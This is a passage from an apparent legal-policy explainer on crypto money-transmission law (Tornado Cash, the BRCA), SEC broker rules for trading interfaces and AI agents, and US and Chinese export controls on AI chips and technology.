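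The pools resemble anonymizing software under FinCEN's four questions, because the depositor owns the value, the contract stores it, and no intermediary has total independent control. But those questions come from FinCEN's guidance on wallets. For mixers, FinCEN separately considers whether someone accepts coins and sends them on. A pool does both, much like a kiosk, so a prosecutor can argue that the people who ran the business around it were its operators.

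### The sanctions ruling

The first major test came from sanctions law. In August 2022 the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) put Tornado Cash on its sanctions list, which barred Americans from using it. OFAC alleged that the mixer had helped launder $7 billion, including money stolen by the Lazarus Group, a North Korean hacking organisation. Six users sued to challenge the listing.

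In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, decided in November 2024, the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit ruled for the users. The law behind the sanctions let OFAC block the "property" of a foreign national or entity, and the court held that the immutable contracts were not property because no one could own them. According to BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash*, the court reasoned that nobody could control these contracts or exclude others from using them. The judges called OFAC's concerns about money laundering "undeniably legitimate" and suggested that Congress might update the law.

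The ruling's reasoning would probably not extend to the many groups that, as BCLP notes, keep some control over the decentralized networks they run. The court also did not decide whether Tornado Cash's founders were money transmitters. It considered whether anyone owned the software, while the criminal case concerned what people had done with it. OFAC removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list in March 2025, but the prosecution continued.

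### The prosecution of Roman Storm

Federal prosecutors in New York charged two of the three founders, Roman Storm and Roman Semenov, in August 2023 with separate counts of conspiring to launder money, violate sanctions and operate an unlicensed money transmitting business. Semenov is still at large.

Storm asked Judge Katherine Polk Failla to dismiss the case. According to DLA Piper (2024), he argued that Tornado Cash was not a money transmitter because users kept "total independent control" of their funds and paid no fee for transmission. Failla denied the motion in September 2024. Blockworks' *Judge denies motion to dismiss case against Tornado Cash founder* quotes her as calling it "an overstatement" that Storm was on trial merely for writing code. Coin Center, a cryptocurrency policy group that had filed a brief supporting Storm, complained in *The disappointing denial of Tornado dev's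 motion to dismiss* that the ruling skipped over the serious issues and set a dangerous precedent.

In an April 2025 memorandum, Deputy Attorney General Todd Blanche declared that the Justice Department was not a regulator of digital assets. The following month prosecutors narrowed the case against Storm. They dropped the allegation that he had conspired to run an unregistered business (branch B) but kept the allegation that he had conspired to transmit funds he knew to be criminal (branch C). This made Storm's knowledge central to the trial, but it did not settle whether the developer of software that never holds users' money can "transmit" it at all. Steptoe's *DOJ Trims Charges in Tornado Cash Case* describes this as the more fundamental question.

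At trial, prosecutors presented Tornado Cash as a business. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, Storm and his partners built its core features, paid for critical infrastructure, advertised untraceable transfers and cashed out more than $12 million. The office also said Storm kept the service running after the FBI publicly attributed one large theft to the Lazarus Group. Prosecutors asked why the founders had not adopted stronger safeguards. The defence replied that Tornado Cash was a privacy tool, that most of the money passing through it was unrelated to crime, and that its makers were no more responsible for criminal use than the makers of a disappearing-message app.

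On 6 August 2025 the jury convicted Storm on the transmission count and deadlocked on the other two. The verdict is weak evidence about the control test because the jurors gave no reasons. They may have thought the founders controlled the funds, thought control was unnecessary, or given most weight to the profits. Morris reported from the courtroom that Failla saw many possible grounds for appeal on this count. She declined to send Storm to jail.

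Storm asked for an acquittal in September 2025, and Failla heard argument on the motion in April 2026. She had not ruled by late August, when she set a retrial on the two deadlocked counts for 26 April 2027. Those counts carry up to 40 years in prison, according to The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026). Storm's lawyers have pointed her to a recent Supreme Court decision that the internet provider Cox was not liable for customers' music piracy.

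A newer appeal involving the mixer Bitcoin Fog is of little help. On 25 September 2026 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the conviction of its operator, Roman Sterlingov. Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction* describes a dispute over whether Washington was the right place for the trial and whether the forensic evidence was reliable. Bitcoin Fog also took in users' coins and paid out different ones, so it was an anonymizing service in FinCEN's sense, and Sterlingov could not have made Storm's argument about immutable contracts.

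### What the Blockchain Regulatory Certainty Act would exempt

The *Blockchain Regulatory Certainty Act of 2026* (S. 3611), which Senators Cynthia Lummis and Ron Wyden introduced in January 2026, would protect a "non-controlling developer or provider". This is someone who, in the regular course of operations, has neither the legal right nor the "unilateral and independent ability" to "control, initiate upon demand, or effectuate" transactions in users' digital assets without the approval, consent or direction of "any other third party".

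Either the right or the ability to control the funds is enough to lose the protection. An exchange that holds customers' keys is therefore still subject to money transmission rules, even if its contracts forbid it to use the keys.

The words "unilateral and independent" protect a company that holds one of two necessary keys, and they may also protect people who divide control among themselves. Suppose three unrelated developers each hold a key to a smart contract, and any two keys are needed to change where it sends money. If all three developers instead worked for one company, the company could make that change on its own and would lose the exemption. A court would have to decide whether a looser group also counts as one provider.

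The three verbs cover starting and completing a transaction, but the bill does not define "control" or mention the power to block. A website operator who can refuse to pass on a user's request probably lacks control in the bill's sense if the user can still send it to the contract by another route. The phrase "in the regular course of operations" is also open to dispute. A developer who keeps an emergency key but has never used it might argue that the key doesn't count, and a prosecutor would answer that the developer has the power to use it every day.

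The table compares the likely results.

| Business | FinCEN's 2019 guidance | S. 3611 |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange that holds customers' keys | Money transmitter | No exemption |
| Wallet app with the only key on the user's phone | Not a transmitter | Exempt |
| Company that adds one of two required keys and does nothing else | Not a transmitter | Exempt |
| Mixer that takes in coins and pays out others | Money transmitter | No exemption |
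| Publisher of mixing software | Not a transmitter | Exempt |
| Operator of a paid website for an immutable pool | Disputed | Probably exempt |

A developer who meets the definition would not count as a money transmitting business under the Bank Secrecy Act, or as engaged in money transmitting under section 1960. The bill as introduced made no express exception for a developer who knew that criminals were using the software, so it would probably have removed liability under branch C as well as the other two. Prosecutors could still have brought charges under other laws, such as money laundering laws. The bill also preserves duties that arise from conduct it does not protect, though it is unclear how much conduct that would include.

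A later version narrowed the protection. Coin Center's *The BRCA is ready to become law* says that the Senate Banking Committee added an exception so that branch C would still apply to anyone who acts with "specific intent" to transfer funds they know to be criminal. This seems to require more than general awareness that thieves use a program. It is debatable whether the exception would cover Storm, who knew about particular thefts but did not handle the deposits himself.

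That version was part of the CLARITY Act, a much larger bill on cryptocurrency markets. The Senate Banking Committee presented this part of the bill as protection for developers and infrastructure providers who "do not control customer funds". The CLARITY Act failed to advance in the Senate on 15 September 2026 (CBS News, *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill*, 2026). The vote on the procedural motion was 49 to 50, short of the 60 votes needed (Williams, *Trump-Backed Crypto Bill Crashes Into Senate Roadblock*, 2026).

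In *Issue 110* (2026) of a newsletter critical of the industry, Molly White attributes the defeat largely to a dispute over President Trump's cryptocurrency profits and the bill's ethics provisions. No Democrat voted for the motion, and two of the three Republicans who opposed it were worried that other parts of the bill would draw deposits away from community banks. The defeat was therefore not a clear rejection of the control test, but developers still depend on FinCEN's guidance, the courts and the Justice Department's current policy, which a later administration could reverse.

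### The case for the exemption and the case against it

Developers argue that a transmitter's duties make no sense for someone who does not control the funds. The publisher of a wallet app may never learn who uses it, and cannot stop a suspicious payment or return stolen coins. Requiring the publisher to register would not change this, but would expose the publisher to prison for failing to carry out duties it cannot perform. Coin Center adds that, without the exemption, the CLARITY Act would still have set up a market structure for large intermediaries and token issuers but left out the people who build free and open infrastructure. In its view, removing the exemption would therefore have helped the largest and most regulated businesses.

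Coin Center also points out that supporters had accepted a narrower protection. An early House version kept non-controlling developers from being classified as any kind of "financial institution" under the Bank Secrecy Act, and critics objected that securities brokers might use it to avoid their ordinary duties. Later versions covered only money transmission and closely similar classifications.

The National Sheriffs' Association's *Regulating the Digital-Asset Marketplace and CLARITY* (2026) argues that Congress should regulate every participant according to its activities and risks. The sheriffs say that mixers exist only to hide the movement of money. This argument from purpose is disputed because financial privacy has lawful uses. Their stronger argument comes from a letter they quote from the National Association of Assistant U.S. Attorneys, which represents federal prosecutors. The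 prosecutors warn that many criminal operations deliberately avoid custody while routing and profiting from users' transactions. If the law covers only businesses with "formal control", a business can restructure its service to avoid having that control and still keep its customers and income.

Under a control test, relabelling the Tornado Cash mixer as a privacy tool would achieve nothing, but making its contracts immutable might change the legal result. Immutability also removes powers that can protect the public. The sheriffs describe responsible platforms that screen users, warn them about scams and freeze transactions when the police ask. A platform that can freeze payments may well have duties under a control test, but it might avoid them by permanently giving up that power. This creates an awkward incentive, though immutability also prevents the developers from stealing the deposits.

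The sheriffs would prefer to delete the exemption. Failing that, they support a proposal by Senator Catherine Cortez Masto that would exclude some developers from it based on factors including custody, the ability to transact, participation in an operation that helps others make transfers, and compensation. They also suggest that the Treasury could regulate a business that earns at least $1 million a year from a decentralized platform, has employees, works to increase the platform's traffic, and either helped build or run the platform or can propose changes to it. These tests would cover a business like the one prosecutors described at Storm's trial, even without proof that anyone could move users' funds. But they would be less predictable than a control test, and a court would have to decide how much a fee matters when the other factors are weak.

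Much of the practical dispute is about the "front end", the website or app through which most people reach a smart contract. The sheriffs see it as a good place for identity checks because people without technical skills depend on it. An expert could avoid the checks by using the contract directly, but the operator of a front end can still do things that the developer of an immutable contract can't, such as refuse service to a known thief. The CLARITY Act would only have directed the Treasury to issue guidance for front ends, which the sheriffs considered too weak. For trading software, staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission have instead set conditions that an interface must meet to avoid registration as a broker.

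"Relayers" are an even harder case. A relayer is a third party that charges a fee to help Tornado Cash users withdraw coins without revealing their addresses. It cannot take the coins, so S. 3611 would probably exempt it, but Cortez Masto's participation and compensation factors both count against it. The Block, citing court documents, reports that Chainalysis, the analytics firm that helped the government build its case against Storm, earned relayer fees in 2022.

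## Trading software: when an interface becomes a broker

A company can be a broker under US securities law even if it never controls its customers' money and so passes the control test for money transmission. Courts consider several activities together, such as giving advice, finding investors and sending orders to a market. In April 2026, staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) listed in unusual detail what a trading app for crypto securities may do without registering as a broker. An AI agent that chooses trades for its user does not fit the list well.

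### What makes someone a broker

The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 defines a broker as a person in the business of "effecting transactions in securities for the account of others". Someone who buys shares on a stock exchange for clients is clearly a broker. Most brokers must register with the SEC and join a self-regulatory organisation, usually the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). They must also meet standards for suitable recommendations, good execution of orders, capital and record-keeping.

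For less obvious cases, the SEC's *Guide to Broker-Dealer Registration* (2008) focuses on what a business does. Under the guide, a business may need to register if it helps to solicit, negotiate or execute trades, if its pay depends on the size or outcome of a deal, or if it handles other people's money or securities.

Each activity gives the business a way to harm a customer. An adviser can recommend a bad investment, and a firm that holds funds can lose or steal them. A firm that routes orders can send them to a market with worse prices, and one that earns a fee on every trade has a reason to encourage customers to trade too often.

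Judge Katherine Polk Failla, who later presided over Roman Storm's trial, applied these factors to software in the *Coinbase opinion* (2024). The SEC had alleged that the crypto company Coinbase acted as an unregistered broker through Wallet, an app that stored each user's private key on the user's own device. Wallet compared prices on outside trading platforms and let users trade on them. Coinbase charged 1% per transaction.

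Failla dismissed this claim. She found that Coinbase had no control over Wallet users' assets and that the user was the "sole decision-maker". She held that comparing prices was not the same as routing orders or recommending investments, and that a commission alone did not make Coinbase a broker. She contrasted Wallet with a firm in an earlier case that had exercised discretion and given instructions on price and volume. She allowed the SEC's claims about Coinbase's main platform to proceed, because there the company handled customers' funds and executed their orders.

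### What the 2026 statement allows

The SEC's *Staff Statement Regarding Broker-Dealer Registration Of Certain User Interfaces* (2026) covers websites, browser extensions and apps that help people trade crypto asset securities, such as tokenised shares, from their own wallets. It calls these products "covered user interfaces". The transactions must be "user-initiated".

Suppose a user wants to buy 20 tokenised shares for at most $50 each. The user enters the security, the number of shares and the price limit, then picks one of the available markets that the interface displays. The software turns these choices into a command that a blockchain can process, and the user's wallet signs and sends it.

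The staff will not object if a company offers this service without registering, as long as it meets certain conditions. The law firm Latham & Watkins counts 12 conditions in *SEC Staff Issues Statement on Broker-Dealer Registration for Cryptoasset Securities Interfaces* (2026). One requires disclosure, and the table groups the rest by the power they limit.

| What the provider may do | Condition | Power it limits |
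|---|---|---|
| Set defaults, such as the largest acceptable price change during a trade | Users can change them, the interface offers educational material, and the provider reviews the defaults against objective factors | Setting the terms of a trade |
| Advertise the interface | It does not solicit specific transactions | Persuading people to buy or sell |
| Choose which markets the software connects to | It evaluates and audits them on objective factors such as liquidity and security | Deciding where users can trade |
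| Connect to a market that it or an affiliate runs | It discloses the link and connects on the same terms as outside interfaces | Favouring its own business |
| Display possible routes for a trade | Users can see other available routes and sort them by factors such as price or speed, and the interface adds no commentary | Steering users to one route |
| Prepare instructions and display market data | The software uses only objective parameters that the provider has disclosed in advance and others can verify | Hiding discretion in the code |
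| Perform the other functions the statement describes | The interface makes no further decisions about market information or trades | Trading on its own judgment |
| Charge a flat fee or a fixed percentage per trade | The fee comes from the user and does not vary with the product, route, market or counterparty | Profiting from a particular choice |

Under the definition of a covered interface, neither the wallet's provider nor the interface may have custody of the user's private key or access to it, even in encrypted form. This is stricter than FinCEN's test for wallets, which depends on whether the company has total independent control over the funds. A platform that stored a user's key so it could trade overnight would apparently fail the SEC staff's condition, even if it never used the key without permission.

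The ban on commentary covers phrases such as "best price" and "most reliable", even when they are true. The staff may be asking for more than the courts would, since Failla found no recommendation even though Coinbase advertised that Wallet helped users "discover the lowest fees". But a provider still has some influence over routes under the staff's conditions, because it decides which markets appear.

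The staff's largest concession is to let interface providers charge users per transaction. The SEC has long treated this kind of pay as a "hallmark" of a broker, according to Latham & Watkins. The staff do not allow payment for order flow, in which a market pays a firm for sending it customers' trades. A provider that charges a percentage still earns more when users trade more, though the ban on soliciting particular trades makes it harder to act on that incentive.

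The provider must also prominently disclose:

- its role, including that it is not registered with or regulated by the SEC as an interface provider;
- its fees and how it calculates them;
- material conflicts of interest and its use of customers' trading information;
- limits on the securities, data and markets available;
- the parameters the software uses to prepare trades and display routes;
- any cybersecurity controls;
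- any protection against fraud or manipulation that exploits users' trading information;
- the markets it connects to and how it vets them;
- any default settings, with their risks and how it chose them.

A provider falls outside the statement if it negotiates terms, solicits specific trades, gives advice or recommendations, arranges finance, processes trade documents, values assets independently, holds or has access to users' funds or securities, executes or settles trades, or takes or routes orders. Doing any of these things does not automatically make the provider a broker, but it can no longer rely on the staff's promise not to object.

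A provider can also lose that protection by "holding itself out" as offering one of these services. A company that advertises investment advice may therefore fall outside the statement even if its software gives none. Calling an advisory product a wallet, however, doesn't qualify it for protection.

### Temporary relief, and objections from both sides

The statement expresses the views of staff in one SEC division, and the Commission has neither approved nor disapproved it. It has no legal force, so it does not change the definition of a broker that a court would apply. It covers only apps for trading crypto asset securities, not apps for trading ordinary shares. Unless the Commission acts first, the staff will treat it as withdrawn five years after its publication on 13 April 2026.

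In *Interfacing With Our Inner Demons*, SEC Commissioner Hester Peirce (2026) welcomes the statement but wants a more permanent approach. In Peirce's view, the law is already clear that software does not become a broker solely because it displays prices, formats messages for a user to sign or transmits instructions to a blockchain. If so, many providers never needed the permission the staff are offering. Peirce cites the Coinbase ruling and says past SEC actions have "contorted the term 'broker' beyond recognition".

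SIFMA, a trade association for securities firms, objects from the other side. Its *Staff Statement Regarding Broker-Dealer Registration of CUIs* (2026) calls the SEC staff's statement a major change from how "broker" has historically been interpreted and asks for formal rulemaking with public comment. SIFMA also warns that unregistered interfaces would remain outside the SEC's existing surveillance, so the agency might discover harm only after it has happened. Many of SIFMA's members are registered brokers who could lose business to these interfaces, but its point about surveillance does not depend on their interests. The SEC staff's statement suggests that providers keep records but does not require them to register or report to the SEC. The law firm Dechert also observes that companies can now provide services resembling those of some registered brokers, and charge for each transaction,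 without joining FINRA.

Other objections concern what the list leaves out. Alston & Bird's *When Is a Crypto Interface a Broker?* (2026) describes the staff's approach as functional, since the result depends on how software behaves, but finds no clear answer for API middleware or analytics tools, which may strongly influence a trade without transmitting it. Much agent infrastructure is this kind of software. It is also unclear whether a complicated optimisation model counts as neutral if its provider has disclosed how it works but has financial ties to some of the markets the model ranks.

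The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives, has given similar relief to a single developer, Phantom Technologies. Its conditions differ somewhat from those of the SEC's staff, so a company offering several kinds of trades through one interface may have to meet both sets.

### The broader definition the SEC abandoned

In 2022, the SEC tried a much broader approach to trading software. Its proposal concerned exchanges, which bring buyers and sellers together, rather than brokers, which act for customers. According to Morrison Foerster's *The SEC Redefines "Exchange"*, the SEC believed some newer systems worked much like regulated marketplaces but didn't have the same obligations.

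The proposal called these "communication protocol systems". On an ordinary exchange, buyers and sellers submit firm orders, which they must honour. The newer systems also let them express interest without committing themselves. For example, a fund might say it would consider selling a large block of bonds, and the software might then prompt possible buyers to ask for a price and negotiate.

KPMG's *SEC Proposal Could Impact Crypto DeFi* breaks the proposed definition of an exchange into two parts. A system would have to bring together buyers and sellers of securities using "trading interest", and make available established, non-discretionary methods for them to interact and agree on terms. A system that met both parts would have had to register either as an exchange or as a broker-dealer, in which case it would also have had to follow the rules for alternative trading systems.

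KPMG warned that this could cover "virtually any software widget or API that facilitates trading in securities". Goodwin's *SEC Proposes Rules to Regulate DeFi* (2022) pointed to the words "makes available", which could make developers responsible for a system merely because they offered it to others. The SEC had not defined "communication protocol system" either. SIFMA made the same complaint in comments reproduced in Markets Media's *SIFMA Opposes Proposed Changes to Exchange Definition* (2022). Bloomberg, which sells financial data and trading software, called the proposal "unworkable in its current form" and suggested a more targeted framework.

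KPMG's reading may be too broad. An ordinary email connector does not set up a method for agreeing on a securities trade, so it would probably not have met the second part of the test. A tool API that let one agent ask others for bond prices and guided them towards a deal could well have met both parts. The developer of something in between would have had little guidance, and could have ended up running an unregistered exchange by guessing wrong.

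The SEC never adopted the definition and withdrew the proposal, along with 13 others, on 12 June 2025 (Swan and Appelman, 2025, *SEC Withdraws 14 Pending Rule Proposals*). The agency does not intend to finalise it and would need to issue a new proposal to return to the subject (SEC, 2025, *Amendments Regarding the Definition of "Exchange" and Alternative Trading Systems*).

The 2022 definition could have covered new kinds of trading software without an amendment, but developers could not tell which software it covered. The 2026 list is easier to follow because it names particular features, and a provider can design its product around them. But the staff must revisit the list when software does something it does not describe, such as choosing the trade.

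### When an agent chooses the trade

In 2026 the brokerage Robinhood began letting customers connect outside AI agents to a dedicated trading account through the Model Context Protocol. LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026), by lawyers at Husch Blackwell, explains that a customer can review each trade or let the agent trade without confirmation. Either way, Robinhood's disclosures treat the agent's investment decisions as the customer's own.

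That contract does not determine who is a broker. Robinhood is already registered, but the lawyers consider the law unsettled for firms that license, integrate or enable autonomous trading software. They single out firms that create the pathway through which an agent places its orders. In June 2026, seven members of Congress asked the SEC when an agent or its developer would have to register, and whether using a third-party agent changes a broker's duties (Foster and Sherman, *Request for Information re Agentic Trading*, 2026).

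The staff statement describes software that converts "user-identified" parameters into commands. Its examples of parameters are whether to buy or sell, the volume, the security, and the price or price range. It does not define "user-initiated" or mention AI agents, so the last column of this table, which concerns an agent built into a covered interface, is an inference from the statement's wording.

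| User's instruction | What the software decides | Is the trade user-initiated? |
|---|---|---|
| "Buy 20 shares of this company at $50 or less" | Nothing beyond the user's limits | Probably |
| "Buy $100 of this share whenever it falls 5%" | When to trade, under a fixed rule | Probably |
| "Keep my portfolio at 60% shares and 40% bonds" | When and how much to trade, and perhaps which securities | Uncertain |
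| "Invest $5,000 in promising energy companies" | Which securities to buy, how much, when and at what price | Probably not |

The energy investor has hardly "identified" a security without naming a company. A provider could argue that the investor still initiated the trades by starting the agent and setting a budget, and the statement does accept price ranges and default settings. But the agent would also be choosing price and volume, much like the broker that Failla contrasted with Coinbase Wallet. WilmerHale's *SEC Staff Issues Broker-Dealer Registration Guidance for Certain User Interfaces* (2026) calls the permitted transactions "self-directed", which also describes this agent's trades poorly.

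Even if the trade counted as user-initiated, the provider would still have to meet the other conditions. An agent that selects companies makes decisions about securities transactions, and the statement forbids these except as part of the functions it describes. The software must also use objective parameters that others can verify. Foster and Sherman note that generative AI's output can be unpredictable and hard to reproduce or audit, so a provider might struggle to show that its agent met this requirement.

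Asking the user to approve every trade would help with initiation, but an agent that proposes buying a particular company's shares and waits for a "yes" appears to be making an investment recommendation, which the statement also excludes. The proposal could also raise a question under the law on investment advisers. Debevoise's *Agentic AI in Retail Investing* (2025) warns that an agentic tool that generates and provides investment advice could trigger registration under that law.

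The result might differ if the user brought an agent from another company. The interface could then treat the agent's instructions as the user's and remain neutral, while the questions about advice and discretion applied to the agent's developer. If the developer also held the user's private key, it would have access to the user's assets, which is another traditional sign of a broker.

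## AI chips: performance thresholds in export controls

The United States controls exports of AI chips mainly through numerical limits on their performance. A company cannot avoid these limits by renaming a chip, but it can by building a slightly weaker one. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, has done this several times for the Chinese market. The US rules also contain a purpose test, which exempts some chips if their makers neither designed nor marketed them for data centres. In October 2026 China proposed its own controls, some of which involve AI agents. The proposal treats sending a model abroad differently from letting foreigners use it online.

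### How a control list works

Dual-use goods are products with both civilian and military uses. A machine tool that shapes car parts can also shape missile parts, and a chip that can train a translation model can also train one that finds targets in drone footage. Governments publish control lists that describe in technical terms which products may need an export licence. These lists avoid the need to ban all dual-use exports, which would end much of the world's trade in technology, or to rely on buyers to describe their plans, which would reward those who lie.

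The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, maintains the Commerce Control List, the US list for dual-use goods. The list's main entry for AI chips is 3A090, where "3" stands for electronics, "A" for physical products and components, and "090" for the particular entry. Each entry gives technical parameters, the reasons for the control, the destinations it covers and any exceptions. Separate entries cover related software and technology, such as software "specially designed" for developing the chips.

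An exporter compares its product with the parameters, checks whether the destination requires a licence, and then looks for an exception. If a licence is required and no exception applies, the exporter applies to BIS, which may start from a presumption of approval, a presumption of denial or neither. A product that matches no entry can usually be exported without a licence, unless a catch-all control applies because of the buyer or the intended use.

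### Total processing performance and performance density

The United States introduced its first broad controls on AI chips in October 2022. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) rewrote entry 3A090 around two measures. The first is total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, added up over all the processing units on the chip

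MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third, and AI models require enormous numbers of them. The formula includes a factor of 2 because the industry counts the multiplication and the addition as two operations.

Bit length is the size of the numbers the chip multiplies. Including it in the score prevents a chip from scoring higher just because it works with shorter, less precise numbers. For example, 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers gives a TPP of 4,800, and so does 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, its highest score counts.

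The second measure is performance density:

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimetres

A die is the piece of silicon that holds the circuits. The applicable area includes only logic dies made with newer, non-planar transistors. A chip with a TPP of 4,000 and an applicable area of 800 square millimetres has a density of 5.

The entry uses these measures to define two groups of chips. A chip belongs to a group if it meets both conditions in any one row.

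| Group | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 or more, but less than 4,800 | 1.6 or more, but less than 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 or more, but less than 5.92 |

### Where the stated market matters

A note to the entry exempts chips that are "not designed or marketed for use in datacenters" and have a TPP below 4,800. Non-datacenter chips at or above 4,800 are not exempt, but their intended market may still qualify them for Notified Advanced Computing, an exception that is easier for the exporter than a full licence. The exporter notifies BIS before the first shipment to China, and US agencies have 25 days to decide whether the shipment may go ahead. The exception excludes military buyers and uses.

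The 2023 rule therefore treated exports to China as follows:

| Chip | Designed or marketed for data centres | Neither designed nor marketed for them |
|---|---|---|
| TPP of 4,800 or more | Full licence | Notification |
| Group a, TPP below 4,800 | Full licence | Exempt from 3A090 |
| Group b | Notification | Exempt from 3A090 |

This test resembles the EU AI Act's "intended purpose", but it gives a chip's design as much weight as its marketing. A maker cannot exempt a chip designed for data centres by advertising it to gamers, and a gaming chip can lose its exemption if its maker starts marketing it to data centres.

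BIS added the exemption to keep the new thresholds from covering more non-data-centre chips as those chips improved. The law firm Baker McKenzie gives certain high-end gaming chips as an example of exempt chips.

### The RTX 4090 and the RTX 4090D

Nvidia's fastest gaming card in October 2023 was the GeForce RTX 4090. It could perform about 330 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gave it a TPP of about 5,285. That was above the threshold of 4,800, so the exemption for gaming chips did not apply, even though many of the card's Chinese buyers wanted it only for games.

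Nvidia responded with the RTX 4090D, a version for China with fewer active processing units. Its TPP was about 4,707, 11% lower than the original's and 2% below the threshold. It was reportedly only about 5% slower in games.

To qualify for the gaming exemption, Nvidia had to reduce the new card's performance and also keep selling it as a gaming card, because the purpose test still applied. The card's die measures about 609 square millimetres, so its performance density was about 7.7, well above the 5.92 limit. A chip with the same figures that was designed or marketed for data centres would have needed a full licence for sale in China.

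A buyer could still put several of these cards in a server and use them for AI. But gaming and data-centre chips differ in capability as well as in label. The 4090D has much less memory than Nvidia's main data-centre chips and lacks their fast direct links to other chips, so it is less suitable for training very large models.

### The A800, the H800 and the reason for density

The October 2022 rule covered a chip only if it combined high processing performance with the ability to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100 data-centre chip met both conditions. For China, Nvidia made the A800, which had the same processing performance but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes per second. It also made a similar version of the more powerful H100, called the H800.

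Slower connections matter because companies train large models on many chips at once, but engineers can arrange the work so that the chips exchange less data. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

The 2023 rule removed interconnect bandwidth, the speed of connections between chips, from the test, as the National Law Review notes. The A800, with a total processing performance (TPP) of about 4,992, was now above the threshold on that measure alone, and so was the much faster H800.

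The density parameter addressed a different workaround. BIS feared that buyers would replace each restricted chip with several smaller data-centre chips that together were equally powerful. If a company divided an 800-square-millimetre chip with a TPP of 9,600 into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of 2,400, half the top threshold. Its density would still be 12, however, so it would still fall into group a. An administration official quoted in Export Compliance Daily said the two parameters set "a bright line restriction".

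A chipmaker can lower the density by spreading the same processing power over more silicon, but this makes each chip more expensive. It can also reduce processing power and keep other valuable features, as Nvidia did with its next chip for China.

### From the H20 to the H200

The H20, which Nvidia began selling in 2024, had a TPP of about 2,368 and a density of about 2.9. The nearest limits were 2,400 and 3.2, so the chip fell just outside both groups even though Nvidia openly sold it for data centres. It had only about 15% of the H100's processing performance, which made it weak for training, but it could read data from its memory faster. This made it useful for serving customers, because memory speed is especially important when a chip runs a finished model and must repeatedly read the model's parameters to generate text.

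In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia it would need a licence to sell its H20 chip to China. By August the government had agreed to grant licences in return for 15% of the revenue. The published thresholds did not change during these months, so complying with them did not guarantee Nvidia access to the Chinese market.

President Trump announced a larger change on 8 December 2025. According to JD Supra, the administration would allow sales to China of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's competing MI325X in exchange for a 25% fee. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this policy into effect in January. BIS would review applications for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second case by case, instead of presuming denial.

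The H200's TPP is about 15,800 and the MI325X's is about 20,900. The government appears to have set its thresholds this time to fit existing chips, whereas Nvidia had designed the 4090D to fit a threshold already in place.

A chip below both limits still needs a licence, and the applicant must meet conditions that have little to do with performance. For example:

- exports must not delay orders from customers in the United States;
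- total shipments of the product to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of those to US customers for use in the United States;
- the buyer must screen its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access;
- an independent laboratory in the United States must confirm the technical specifications for every shipment, though it may test a sample.

The laboratory requirement addresses a weakness in the 2023 formula, which relies on the highest figure a chip's maker claims for its peak performance. Makers usually want to advertise high speeds, but a legal limit gives them a reason to state lower ones. The January rule also requires the applicant to explain any changes to the product's specifications since its launch.

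### Renting chips in another country

A Chinese company can use American chips without importing them by renting time in a data centre abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents a new rule as a way to stop such rentals from getting around the limits on physical shipments. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026.

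According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP in total (about 760 H200s) to certain foreign companies. These companies have their headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

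Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by dividing its Chinese customers among them. The rule also applies to a data centre that takes on Chinese customers after receiving the chips. Data centres that already exceeded the limit when BIS published the rule have 90 days to obtain a licence.

The rule also adds licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying buyers based in the United States. It formally removes most of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing system that the Trump administration had already declined to enforce. The removed parts include the control on the weights of some AI models, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves.

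The "designed or marketed" test remains, but companies that make or package certain advanced chips must presume that the chips belong in group a and that their designers intend them for data centres. Morrison Foerster reports that the November rule narrows the ways to overcome this presumption when BIS has not approved or authorised the designer. Such a designer's statement that a chip is for gaming may therefore not be enough.

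### China's draft controls on AI technology

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed changes to their catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with permission. The draft would add 14 prohibited and 26 restricted technologies, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that 23 of the 40 concern AI, some of them involving models, agents and computing clusters.

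The export ban on agent technology depends on whom the agents serve. According to Global Times, the draft would ban exports of core technologies for agents that serve key national information infrastructure, national defence and core government affairs. The ban could therefore cover an agent that works for a defence ministry but not one that works for a department store, even if both use the same orchestration layer. The draft exempts technology already in the public domain, for instance through open-source release or academic papers.

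The draft covers the overseas deployment of models containing restricted technology, but not access to them through websites, apps or APIs. EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) describes this as a line between transferring technology and providing access. The distinction makes sense if the aim is to keep technology from leaking. A company that installs a model in a foreign data centre creates a copy that someone there might steal. If it keeps the model in China and sells access, it can watch how customers use the model and cut them off.

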